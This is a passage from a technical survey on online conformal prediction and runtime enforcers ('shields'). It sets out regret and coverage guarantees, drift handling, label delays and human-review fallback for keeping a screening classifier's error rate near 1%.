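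One way to exclude the useless rule is to penalise large sets. Bhatnagar and colleagues use the quantile loss, which adds α for each unit by which the score threshold is higher than necessary and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too low. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. With a suitable step size, the regret of adaptive conformal inference grows like √T, while the useless rule's regret grows like T even on some simple data. But low regret does not cap the number of referrals, because even the best fixed threshold may require many.

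*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies guarantees on the length of prediction intervals. If every ordering of the data is equally likely, a method can come close to the target coverage with intervals no longer than the best fixed interval or a chosen minimum width, whichever is larger. If the data can arrive in any order, a method that keeps its longest interval within a factor μ of that length will, on some sequences, exceed αT mistakes by a factor of roughly log(1/w)/log μ, where w is the minimum width as a share of the full range. For w = 0.001 and μ = 10, this factor is 3, ignoring constants, which would violate a 1% error bound. The result doesn't apply directly to a screening classifier, because its prediction sets contain at most two labels.

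A guarantee can also cover shorter stretches of the stream. Bhatnagar and colleagues combine many learners, each active for a limited time, and keep regret to the order of √k on every window of k items simultaneously. This limits the loss in a window but doesn't limit the number of errors.

Liang and colleagues instead aim to keep the error probability on each item, given the past, close to α. Their method restarts its calibration when it detects drift. If the distribution changes abruptly N times over T items, the gaps between the error probability and α have a total on the order of √((N + 1)T), and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

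This result requires independent draws. The running example meets this condition once we fix the sequence of regimes, but the regime changes every 550 items on average. The average gap is then on the order of √(1/550), or about 4 percentage points, and does not shrink as the stream grows. That gap is too large to support a 1% guarantee for each item.

An operator can protect particular groups by keeping a separate level for each language or traffic source. With γ = 0.005, each group can have up to 3 errors beyond its permitted 1%. The error rate can therefore reach 1.03% in a group of 10,000 items and 4% in a group of 100.

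Dividing the groups ever more finely eventually fails. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers methods that guarantee the target coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution. If no single input has positive probability, any such method is as uninformative as the useless rule.

Another option is to group items by the threshold the method used. Liu and colleagues describe multivalid conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage at each threshold as well as overall. The useless rule does not meet this guarantee because one of its thresholds covers every item and the other covers none. But the multivalid method adapts slowly to abrupt changes.

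### Enforcers from runtime verification

Researchers in runtime verification use enforcers, also called shields, which override individual decisions to keep a property true. *Runtime Consultants* (2025) notes that classical shields handle only safety properties, whose violations can be detected after finitely many steps. Safety properties include bounds on the running average but not bounds on its limit.

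The simplest enforcer in the framework of Cano and colleagues outputs 1 if the average so far is at most p, and 0 otherwise. This keeps the average close to p for any process, but ignores how many decisions are overridden. Minimising overrides requires information about how the probabilities of the outcomes evolve, so that the enforcer can compare the expected number of overrides if it keeps each decision with the number if it changes it.

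*Fairness Shields* (2024) applies this approach to differences in how a classifier treats two groups. The shields guarantee fairness on every run of a fixed length. Over repeated periods, the guarantee holds only if members of each group appear often enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that such shields need no knowledge of the underlying decision-maker, so a trusted third party could run them.

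The shield in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the running average moves away from a chosen point. If the original decision is 1 with fixed probability p and the average after overrides converges to μ, the share of overridden decisions tends to |p − μ|. The shield can estimate p if it is unknown.

If p changes in an unknown way, no non-trivial shield can force the average to converge to a chosen value, but a strong enough shield can keep it within an interval in the long run. For an upper limit of 1%, the shield must override 99% of the 1s when the average reaches that limit, because every original decision might be a 1.

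More precise control requires more overrides. Cano and colleagues tested their energy shields on 18 combinations of data and trained classifier. After 500 people, the shields had made about 25 overrides, and the difference between two groups' acceptance rates averaged 2.6 percentage points. An earlier shield that recalculates its strategy each period made about 6 overrides but left a difference of 7.2 points.

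These enforcers directly control the quantity they average, since changing a rejection to an acceptance changes the acceptance rate. An error rate is harder to control because the enforcer can't identify which decisions are wrong. To reduce the running example's error rate from 1.31% to 1%, an enforcer that could detect errors would have to change only 0.31% of decisions. One that could detect only the regime would have to send 6.2% of items to reviewers, and one that chose items at random would have to send 23.5%.

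### Prompt labels and a fallback

To control an error rate, both approaches need labels soon after each decision. If labels arrive 500 items late, about 500 more errors can occur before the level is adjusted. With this delay and γ = 0.005, the first 10,000 items could contain about 600 errors, although the long-run average would still converge to 1%.

Labels may also come from a reviewer who sees only the referred items. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a system that sees the label only when it declines to predict and asks for it. The aim is to control both the expected coverage and the share of queries on any stream. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as a repeated game with partial feedback. With a suitably designed loss, any strategy whose regret grows more slowly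 than the number of rounds achieves at least the target coverage in the long run.

A random audit is a simpler remedy. If reviewers label a random 5% of items, the update can count each error they find 20 times. With γ = 0.005, the *expected* number of errors beyond the permitted 1% is then at most 22. But each error found lowers the level by about 10 percentage points, so an error found when the level is 1% makes the classifier output both labels for about the next 1,800 items. Reducing γ to 0.00025 avoids these long runs but raises the limit on expected extra errors to 60.

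The fallback must also be reliable. Adaptive conformal inference counts a set containing both labels as correct, but users receive the reviewer's decision. If the classifier refers a fifth of all items and reviewers get 2% of those wrong, their mistakes add 0.4 percentage points to the service's error rate.

The guarantee also depends on review capacity. If reviewers can handle only 5% of traffic after attacks become more frequent, sending them only items from the degraded regime reduces the error rate to 1.06%, which is still above the bound. The operator would then have to use scores that identify likely errors within that regime, or turn some traffic away.
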